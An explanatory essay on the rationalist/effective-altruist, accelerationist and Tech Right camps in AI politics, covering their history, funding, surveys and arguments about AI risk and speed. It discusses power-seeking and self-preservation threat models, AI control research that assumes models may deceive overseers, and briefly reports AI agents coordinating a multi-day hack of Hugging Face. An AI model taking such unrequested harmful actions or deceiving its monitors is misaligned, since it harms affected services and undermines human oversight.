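# The Tech Right, Accelerationists and Rationalists: Rival Factions in Silicon Valley's AI Politics

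## The three camps and their common origins

Three camps in and around Silicon Valley disagree about what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will become and who should govern it. They are the rationalists and effective altruists of the San Francisco Bay Area, the accelerationists, and the Tech Right. In September 2026 a US Defense Department account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

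The rationalist community grew around the website LessWrong and related blogs. Its members try to reason better by using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. They have nothing to do with the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how time and money can do the most good. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. The two groups overlap heavily, and many people in both think AI could cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists want to speed up technological and capitalist change. Their best-known branch, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022 and calls for the fastest possible AI progress. The Tech Right consists of technology founders and investors who have allied with the American right, most of them with Donald Trump.

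| Camp | What it expects of advanced AI | What it wants from government | Best-known people | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalists and effective altruists | Systems that surpass people and may escape their control, with extinction a live possibility | Anything from mandatory safety testing to an international halt | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, William MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky | LessWrong, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Coefficient Giving |
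| Accelerationists | Abundance and growth; delay and central control are the main dangers | As little restraint as possible, and freedom to publish models | Guillaume Verdon (online, "Beff Jezos"), Marc Andreessen | A loose online movement with few formal bodies |
| Tech Right | A powerful tool on which American wealth and military strength will depend | Light federal rules that override state laws, government contracts, a lead over China | David Sacks, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen | The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund; the software company Palantir |

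Marc Andreessen, the investor who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", belongs to two of these camps. Elon Musk is harder to place. American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (2025) traces his support from effective altruism in 2022 to Ron DeSantis in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2024. Some critics treat the camps as branches of a single ideology.

Much of the argument depends on a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, but some definitions are more demanding. The political scientist Henry Farrell's *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), for example, equates AGI with systems smarter than human beings. Two people who use different definitions can therefore give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about the technology.

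Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Even a perfectly aligned system could do great harm if someone with bad intentions controlled it, so solving alignment would not settle who should control AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their own affairs. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

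### Extropians and the Singularity

The camps are now hostile to one another, but they share a history. Much of it lies in transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The transhumanists with the strongest libertarian bent called themselves Extropians. They gathered around the philosopher Max More in California from the late 1980s, and during the 1990s they argued on an email list about life extension, nanotechnology, digital money and thinking machines. They combined enthusiasm for technology with suspicion of the state, and their early principles included "spontaneous order", a term associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek for arrangements that arise without a planner.

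This circle took its picture of AI from the idea of the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, set out the argument in the early 1990s. He argued that if people build a system smarter than themselves, that system can design a better one, because designing AI is intellectual work. The better system can then do the same, and after enough rounds humans can no longer foresee or steer what happens. In the fastest version, as Farrell puts it, this loop could transform the human condition in an afternoon. The speed depends on whether each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier to reach, and on whether anything outside the software, such as a shortage of chips or slow physical experiments, holds the loop back. In a long exchange of blog posts at the end of 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how abrupt the change would be.

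Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated from past technological trends and predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person.

Farrell objects that current debates about AI still rest on speculation that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, drawing partly on older science fiction, worked out long before anyone had built the systems now being debated. This is a fair warning about how a small group's assumptions can become widely accepted as common sense. It does not show that the assumptions are false, and Farrell grants that these visions are not inherently stupid in a review of Adam Becker's hostile book on the subject.

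Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary compilation, he posted "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians' list and two others on 1 January 2000. On 27 July that year, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

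The institute, called MIRI since 2013, is now among the most pessimistic organizations on AI, but it gives its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so the sooner a superintelligence arrived, the better. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption between 2000 and 2003, after concluding that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, since a system's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has. The task then became to build what he called Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one.

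The old aim remained public for some years. In April 2006 Kip Werking, commenting on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, quoted the institute's website on its mission "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". He asked why people who thought the event likely to go badly would try to bring it forward. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, answered that some of the site's content was four or five years out of date. He wrote that the real intent was to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and to build it only if the research showed that it was. Werking was not satisfied, and his question also applies to any frontier lab that warns about AI while building it. MIRI now holds that all AI development should stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

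The best-known advocate of stopping smarter-than-human machines therefore started out wanting to hasten them, the same goal that effective accelerationism took up in 2022. The accelerationists seem to be connected to this milieu only through ideas, though. Thiel, a leading figure of the Tech Right, gave money to the rationalists, but the early records show no similar ties between the accelerationists and this milieu through money or founders.

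### The Californian Ideology

While the Extropians argued on their mailing list, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two media theorists at the University of Westminster, tried to name the politics of the wider industry. "The Californian Ideology", published in the magazine *Mute* in 1995, argued that Silicon Valley had combined the bohemianism of San Francisco's counterculture with the zeal of hi-tech entrepreneurs. In their account, hippies and free-marketeers could agree because both distrusted the state. Technological determinism united the two groups, who expected computer networks to spread, old hierarchies to lose their power, and individuals to flourish whatever governments did.

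Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired*, replied that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics" and that Europe's state-led technology projects had mostly been disasters. David Hudson, a writer who broadly accepted the thesis, complained that Barbrook and Cameron had treated *Wired* as the voice of a whole industry. The architecture historian Kazys Varnelis later attacked the ideology itself, arguing that the region's growth had depended on defence funding and the exploitation of poor immigrants.

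In 2025, American Affairs published a fuller challenge by a writer who identifies with the technology world. The essay relies on a 2017 study by Greg Ferenstein, David Broockman and Neil Malhotra. Only 24 per cent of the technology elites in that study wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans. The technology elites favoured universal health care and higher taxes on the rich, but they also disliked unions and much regulation, and 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers.

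A 2017 survey shows that "libertarian" is a poor label for the people running technology companies at the time, though it cannot establish what the Valley believed in 1995. These leaders objected to particular government actions much more than to government itself. People with those views could end up asking the state to restrain AI or to buy it.

### Thiel's money and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early backer of Trump in 2016, connects the libertarian strand to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In May 2004, the institute was looking for major donors to match just $10,000 in gifts for Yudkowsky's work, according to its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004). It moved from Atlanta to the Bay Area in February 2005. That December it opened a fundraiser in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and donors reached the limit by the following February.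 Timelines dates his arrival on the institute's board of advisers to 13 February 2006.

Three months later, in May 2006, Stanford University hosted the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day event that still brought together enthusiasts and critics of the Singularity. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropians' list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, names Thiel and Emerson as moderators and Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, as a co-sponsor. The speakers were to include Max More, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose later work did much to spread concern about superintelligence. Todd Davies of Stanford remarked in the release that some people regarded the Singularity as good and worked to hasten it, while others thought it unlikely or even dangerous.

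MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference. At the time, Emerson took care to call it a Stanford event that the institute only co-sponsored. He also wrote that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Emerson had a motive to say this, but Thiel made similar remarks himself. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel, on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit, said that once he had found out about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

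Some accounts credit Thiel with giving the Singularity Institute more than the evidence supports. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 matching challenge "backed by" Thiel. But in its own announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), the institute thanks its "matching fund donors" in the plural, so we can't safely attribute the whole $400,000 to him.

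Firmer figures come from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), they told him that the institute had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Both sides treated these numbers as rough, but they imply that Thiel supplied between 36 and 50 per cent of the institute's income. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's total as $1,627,000. It has no separate entry for Thiel's personal gifts, and it is unclear whether the foundation's total includes matching funds.

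A sum of that size is small compared with what the technology industry now spends on politics, but it mattered a great deal to an organisation with expenses of about $500,000 a year. Thiel's name also mattered. When Karnofsky remarked that few of the impressive people loosely connected with the institute explicitly endorsed its mission, the staff replied that their two biggest endorsers were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

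Karnofsky's visit also brought effective altruism into contact with this circle. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) records that readers had been asking about the institute for some time. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that the institute's people were the ones to deal with it. He saw few achievements that impressed him. He also rejected the argument that a minute chance of success could justify a donation if the stakes were high enough, and the staff said they rejected it too. He discussed the institute's work further in correspondence with Tallinn that spring, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was on the first call. A year later, Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute.

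Effective altruists eventually came round to funding MIRI. The largest donor on MIRI's list is Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky later led and that is now called Coefficient Giving. It gave $15,925,143, nearly ten times the Thiel Foundation's total. Thiel's support had ended by 2015, according to Timelines.

### Timeline

- February 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
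- 2021: Former OpenAI staff, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
- 2022: Effective accelerationism appears online. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the effective altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
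- January 2025: Trump begins a second term, with the former venture capitalist JD Vance as vice president.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- 27 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a post that *Department of War*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces.
- September 2026: Prominent figures in AI call for slower development. Trump calls the danger "a hoax".
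- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections for the Congress that will sit from January 2027.

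## Rationalists and effective altruists: the case for caution

Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked out most of the case for caution before anyone had built a large language model. It consists of four claims. An intelligent system will not necessarily have good goals. Survival and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek them. Developers cannot precisely choose a system's goals through training. A mistake with a system more capable than people may be impossible to undo. Someone who accepts all four claims has reason to fear AI even if nobody builds it with bad intentions.

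### The argument and its weakest step

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where moving along one of two perpendicular axes doesn't change the position on the other. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips and turns the Earth into them, including the people who gave it that goal. Such a machine might fully understand human morality and still have no reason to act on it. The thesis covers only which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that such a machine is likely. It rules out only the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine must also be good, which Yudkowsky himself held in 2000.

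*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis. It argues that the paperclip story is "highly unrealistic" because Bostrom adopted an assumption from classical decision theory, that what an agent knows and what it values are independent variables. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks every combination of intelligence and goals is equally probable, since real systems acquire their knowledge and preferences through the same process. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument requires only that such combinations be possible. Whether the training companies actually use will produce a decent combination is a separate question.

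The claim about survival and resources is known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. A machine must stay switched on whether its goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer, and money and computing power would help with either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the definition from his later book, in which certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across many final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

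Several critics think the argument is weakest at that inference. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that none supports a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. By comparison, money helps with most human projects and most people would like more of it, but very few try to take everybody else's. To conclude that a system will seize power because power is useful, one must also assume that it wants a great deal of power, that the attempt is worth the risk, and that nothing else it values holds it back. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises the same difficulty about self-preservation, and also finds that the case from experiments needs substantially more evidence.

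Some further evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions the incident because one of the organisation's grantees helped to investigate it. The hack shows that AI agents can adopt harmful means that nobody asked for, but not that they would resist being switched off, let alone seek control over people.

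Tarsney's (2025) reply to the sceptics, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concedes part of their point. He put instrumental convergence into a formal decision-theoretic framework and found "at least an element of truth" in it, but also found that it may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. A seat in parliament, for example, gives more power than a fortune for some purposes and less for others. This difficulty shrinks for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since control over everything is the best option for any goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about the systems Yudkowsky fears and much less so about weaker ones. Those who argue for caution on this basis must still show that some system will have a good chance of near-absolute power.

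In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, base their argument mainly on how AI systems are trained. They describe modern AI as grown rather than built. Developers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. They choose how outputs are scored, but not the internal tendencies that produce those outputs, which they mostly cannot read. The book compares this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who love sweet food and use contraception. A system that cares about its users and one that has merely learned what earns approval may behave identically throughout training and so receive the same scores.

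Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued in "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023) that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. Developers can inspect and alter every number in a network and reward or penalise any behaviour they see, which gives them far finer control than natural selection had over the human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares think access to these numbers is of little use to people who don't know what they mean. Present systems mostly do what users want, which is some support for Belrose and Pope. That support is limited because the worry is about how a system will behave once it could win a conflict, and no system has yet been in that position.

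Engineers usually learn from failure, as when a bridge falls and the next one is built better. But an AI system that could outplan its overseers might behave well until nobody could stop it, and the failure would then be irreversible. Yudkowsky says alignment therefore has to work on the "first critical try". How much this matters depends on how much the first system that people cannot safely test differs from those they can. If abilities rise gradually, people will be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* allows that self-improvement might reach diminishing returns and stop, but argues that it would be imprudent to rule out an intelligence explosion.

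### How effective altruists came to fund AI safety

Effective altruists came to the same worry by a different route. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities, which they try to identify by working out how much good each dollar does.

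A recent grant shows the method. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, describes a $10 million grant to a fund that buys contraceptives for poorer countries. GiveWell estimates that the money will provide about 920,000 couple-years of protection that couples would not otherwise have had, or one for every $11. It rates the grant as roughly 19 times as cost-effective as its benchmark. Donors who reason this way look for problems that others neglect, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was funding research on the dangers of AI.

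The same arithmetic can make work on AI risk look like a bargain. Suppose that a $10 million project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 8,000 lives at $1,250 each, while GiveWell's best malaria charities need several thousand dollars to save one. But the one-in-a-million figure is invented, because researchers can't measure a project's effect on extinction the way they measure the effect of bed nets, by comparing malaria deaths with and without them.

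Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, raises the stakes further. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argue that future people matter as much as those now alive and that there could be vastly more of them. If a thousand people are still to be born for every person alive today, the imaginary $10 million project is worth eight million lives rather than 8,000. Some philosophers object that no one is wronged by never coming into existence. Other critics doubt that people can foresee the effects of their actions over centuries. The reasoning also implies that, if the possible future is big enough, a tiny chance of protecting it outweighs any certain good in the present, which many people take as a sign that the calculation is flawed.

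Karnofsky had rejected that last style of argument in 2011, and his later change of mind about AI did not depend on it. In 2016 he wrote that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in 2022 that longtermism is hardly necessary at such odds, because people have ordinary reasons to avoid a danger that may well kill them and their children. Refuting longtermism would therefore leave most of the case for AI safety in place, while showing that the probabilities are far too high would do much more damage to it.

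Karnofsky's grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, puts Coefficient Giving's total grants since 2014 at over $4 billion. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015 and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

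The sums have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. To move faster, the funder has reduced its internal review, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

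This growth has not come at the expense of the poor. Reid puts the commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $1 billion for 2026 and $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. AI safety and global health are receiving roughly equal amounts this year. Giving on this scale, which includes 16 million bed nets for Nigeria, is hard to reconcile with Dylan Gyauch-Lewis's charge in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that the technology elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The complaint that a few rich people decide which problems count is harder to answer, because one couple's foundation supplies most of this money.

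Much of the money also depends on the industry it is meant to make safer, because donors whose wealth is tied to AI have the most to give when AI companies prosper. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of donations to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI and asks what a crash would do to the field's budget.

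### The fraud at FTX

Effective altruism had already had one disastrous experience with a rich donor. Bankman-Fried took up "earning to give", choosing a highly paid career to donate the proceeds, and by 2022 he was the movement's most celebrated example. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some critics blamed not only Bankman-Fried's dishonesty but also the philosophy of maximising expected good, which they argued invites people to take wild risks and break rules. They could point to an interview in March 2022, in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it, and to keep taking it. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2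 per cent, so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about one in 840.

MacAskill and other leaders condemned the fraud at once and correctly pointed to passages they had written years earlier warning against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Few effective altruists would accept Cowen's bet either, and those who work on extinction risk have built their careers on rejecting it. But despite their own warnings, the movement's leaders had not looked hard at a donor whose money and fame were useful to them. The damage was still evident more than a year after the collapse, when Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers surveyed the community in December 2023 and January 2024 and found declining satisfaction.

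### Who belongs

The 2024 EA survey is the fullest description of the membership. About 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left, 68.8 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32.4. Forlini cites these figures to explain why the movement is such a convenient target for the Trump administration. Only 4.5 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the right, and 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian.

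The survey drew 2,078 volunteers. Nobody has a list of effective altruists to draw a random sample from, so the organisers cannot say how representative their respondents are, and they suspect that less committed members are under-represented. Participation also fell. The number of people answering the question on gender dropped by around two-fifths, from about 3,250 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. Small apparent changes in the movement's politics between those years may therefore only reflect who stopped answering.

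Data on the rationalists are thinner. The 2024 survey of LessWrong's readers had 279 respondents. Of those who gave a political label, 36.4 per cent chose liberal, 27.5 per cent libertarian, 17.8 per cent social democrat and 5 per cent conservative. Three people chose "reactionary". Astral Codex Ten has a much larger readership, and in one of its surveys nearly 70 per cent placed themselves on the left half of the political scale. The surveys' questions differ too much for exact comparison, but libertarians seem to be far more common among rationalists than among effective altruists. Neither group looks like a natural constituency for Trump. The libertarian share is also a reminder that many of the people who now want governments to restrain AI do not generally like regulation.

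Such a small and homogeneous community is open to the charge of insularity. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, presents it as a social scene whose friendships, grants and love affairs extend into the institutions that ask for public trust on AI, though he says it is not a secret society. Some of the overlap is public: Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, which his organisation funds. Such connections are hard to avoid in a field that a few dozen people started, and disclosure is the normal remedy. But they still leave the field with few outsiders who have the standing to say that a favoured idea is wrong. The community's best answer is that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who came from academic research rather than LessWrong, have developed similar fears.

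Duncan also reports more serious problems, including psychological workshops that former participants describe as coercive and a splinter sect, the Zizians, whose members have been linked to six deaths. The sect formed around the Bay Area rationalists and then turned against their organisations. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops for the community, has compared the sect's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. Rationalists can fairly object to being judged by people who broke with them, but the complaints about workshops concern the community itself, and some current and former members have called parts of it cult-like. These reports do not affect whether the argument about AI is sound, but they are relevant to how far outsiders should rely on the group's judgement on questions the argument does not settle.

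### Whether to halt or build carefully

People who accept the whole argument still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, no matter how careful the builder is. They want an international treaty to stop the work. Governments would gather advanced chips in places that inspectors can monitor. For anyone outside this system, they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Signatories would have to be ready to impose the ban on countries that refused it, using force as a last resort.

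A larger group wants to build carefully, to regulate, or both. Many of its members work at frontier labs, especially Anthropic. They argue that somebody will build these systems anyway, that cautious developers are better than reckless ones, and that researchers can learn most about dangerous models by studying powerful ones. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving plans to give more than $70 million over two years, helped develop an approach called AI control. Its researchers assume that a model may be trying to deceive them, and they design monitoring and restrictions to prevent serious harm even if it is. Control does not require solving alignment first. If it works for systems of roughly human ability, those systems could do much of the remaining alignment research.

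Yudkowsky and Soares expect such measures to fail once a system is much more capable than its overseers, and they think each additional careful company speeds up the race. The central disagreement is whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Careful building produces knowledge everybody needs if they do, but false confidence if they don't. Coefficient Giving has not chosen a side and describes its approach as spreading its bets across many possible futures.

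Two researchers at Anthropic illustrated the split in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, did not resign, but according to Duncan, he replied within hours that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the risk at more than one in ten within a decade.

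A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is known as their p(doom). Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field answered a questionnaire. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25 per cent. People who thought the danger negligible would probably not have been invited, so the figure describes what the community believes and is poor evidence of the risk itself.

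Critics object that such numbers make guesses look like measurements. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and skill at forecasting next year's events may not extend to an event without precedent. The 2024 LessWrong survey gives a small reason for caution about them. It included a hidden consistency test, which asked readers to value several things, including IQ points and money, against one another in questions that formed a loop. If a person's answers are consistent, the exchange rates around the loop multiply to one. Many respondents' results were far from one, although some of the gap may come from the wording and from a fifth extra IQ point being worth less than the first.

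Rationalists reply that nobody can avoid guessing at the risk. A government that lets a company train a more powerful model is acting as if the risk were low, whether or not it writes down a figure, and others can at least dispute a stated probability. They also point out that their forecasters admit great uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, has given a forecast for the arrival of superintelligence with a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2195.

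How precise the risk estimate must be depends on the policy. If the summit's median is ten times too high, the risk is still 2.5 per cent, and few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. A risk of that size is enough to justify mandatory testing and a good deal of research. A worldwide halt, enforced by military force if necessary, would forgo whatever medicines and growth AI would have brought, so justifying it requires much more confidence in the higher figure.

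## Accelerationists: the case for speed

Accelerationists believe the main thing at stake is the medicines and growth that society would lose by halting AI development. Some argue from economics and others from thermodynamics. They take their name from an older and much gloomier body of philosophy.

### From Deleuze to Beff Jezos

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that dissolves traditional ties and turns everything into goods for sale. They suggested that revolutionaries should push the movement of the world market further instead of withdrawing from it. Revolutionaries would "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche, until it carried people beyond capitalism.

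Nick Land, an English philosopher, did not expect people to benefit. In the 1990s he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick, a group of staff and students who mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and jungle music. The New World quotes his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", which calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. Leaving aside the time travel, the argument is that selection favours firms that automate and reinvest. They outgrow firms that don't, so money flows towards better machines whatever anybody intends, and the whole process looks as if it were aimed at AI. Land later became a leading writer of the online far right. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Land's "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) presented democratic politics as a constant transfer of resources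 from productive people to unproductive ones.

The name "accelerationism" came from a critic, the theorist Benjamin Noys, who applied it to this line of thought around 2010. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams then adopted it for a left-wing programme that would use capitalist technology, especially automation, to move past capitalism. White supremacists also use the word for a different doctrine, which calls for hastening social collapse through violence.

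Effective accelerationism adopted Land's idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence and made it optimistic. Its name parodies effective altruism. RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) dates its launch to a tweet by "Beff Jezos" in May 2022. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers". In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs AI hardware.

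Verdon says he exaggerated on purpose. In an interview published in July 2026 on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said that Twitter's algorithm rewarded opposite extremes, so he invented a character who took the position furthest from AI safety. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to his views, and his longer statements deserve more weight.

### The argument from physics

The fullest of these is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, Bayeslord, published in July 2022. They start from the claim that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to capture and use more of it. In their account, life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence, because markets direct resources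 to the organisms most useful to civilisation. They argue that people should help this process along by letting civilisation grow, use more energy and build AI without restraint.

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who called the mechanism dissipative adaptation. When an outside energy source such as sunlight keeps driving a collection of particles, they keep rearranging. Some rearrangements absorb a lot of energy and release it as heat. These are hard to undo, because the same heat would have to flow back in. The particles can therefore settle into patterns that suit the energy source, without a designer or genes.

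A result from the late 1990s, associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, makes "hard to undo" exact. If a change releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

probability of the change ÷ probability of its reversal = e^(Q/kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases heat equal to ten times kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal.

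Verdon and Bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. But the equation compares a change with its reversal, while their conclusion requires comparing different futures. That comparison also depends on how stable each future is and how easily the system can reach it, and either factor can outweigh the release of heat. For example, a barrel of petrol would release a great deal of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a garage for years. The tendency also does not particularly favour minds, since a forest fire uses up the energy in a forest much faster than the animals living there do.

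Verdon has since turned to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and says he is preparing papers with researchers from Friston's circle. Friston's "free energy" measures how badly an organism's internal model predicts its surroundings, and organisms try to minimise it. The free energy Verdon wants civilisation to capture is energy available to do work. The two quantities share a name but are defined differently, so the link between them still needs a proof.

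The argument about markets draws on biology and economics. Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variation in fitness. By analogy, a society that permits many experiments should improve faster than one that permits few. Verdon and Bayeslord add that regulators work from crude models of an economy they can only partly observe, and that anyone who corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls all of it. This argument is much better than the one from thermodynamics, and it would hold even if England were wrong. It is close to Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

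Fisher's theorem, however, describes a population that survives while its less fit members leave fewer descendants. Hsu gave Verdon the obvious reply that people who fear AI would welcome variety as long as it excluded outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon said that nobody can exclude only those outcomes, because removing the extremes also removes the breakthroughs. That is sometimes true, but biology has flourished even though governments have confined the known stocks of smallpox virus to two laboratories.

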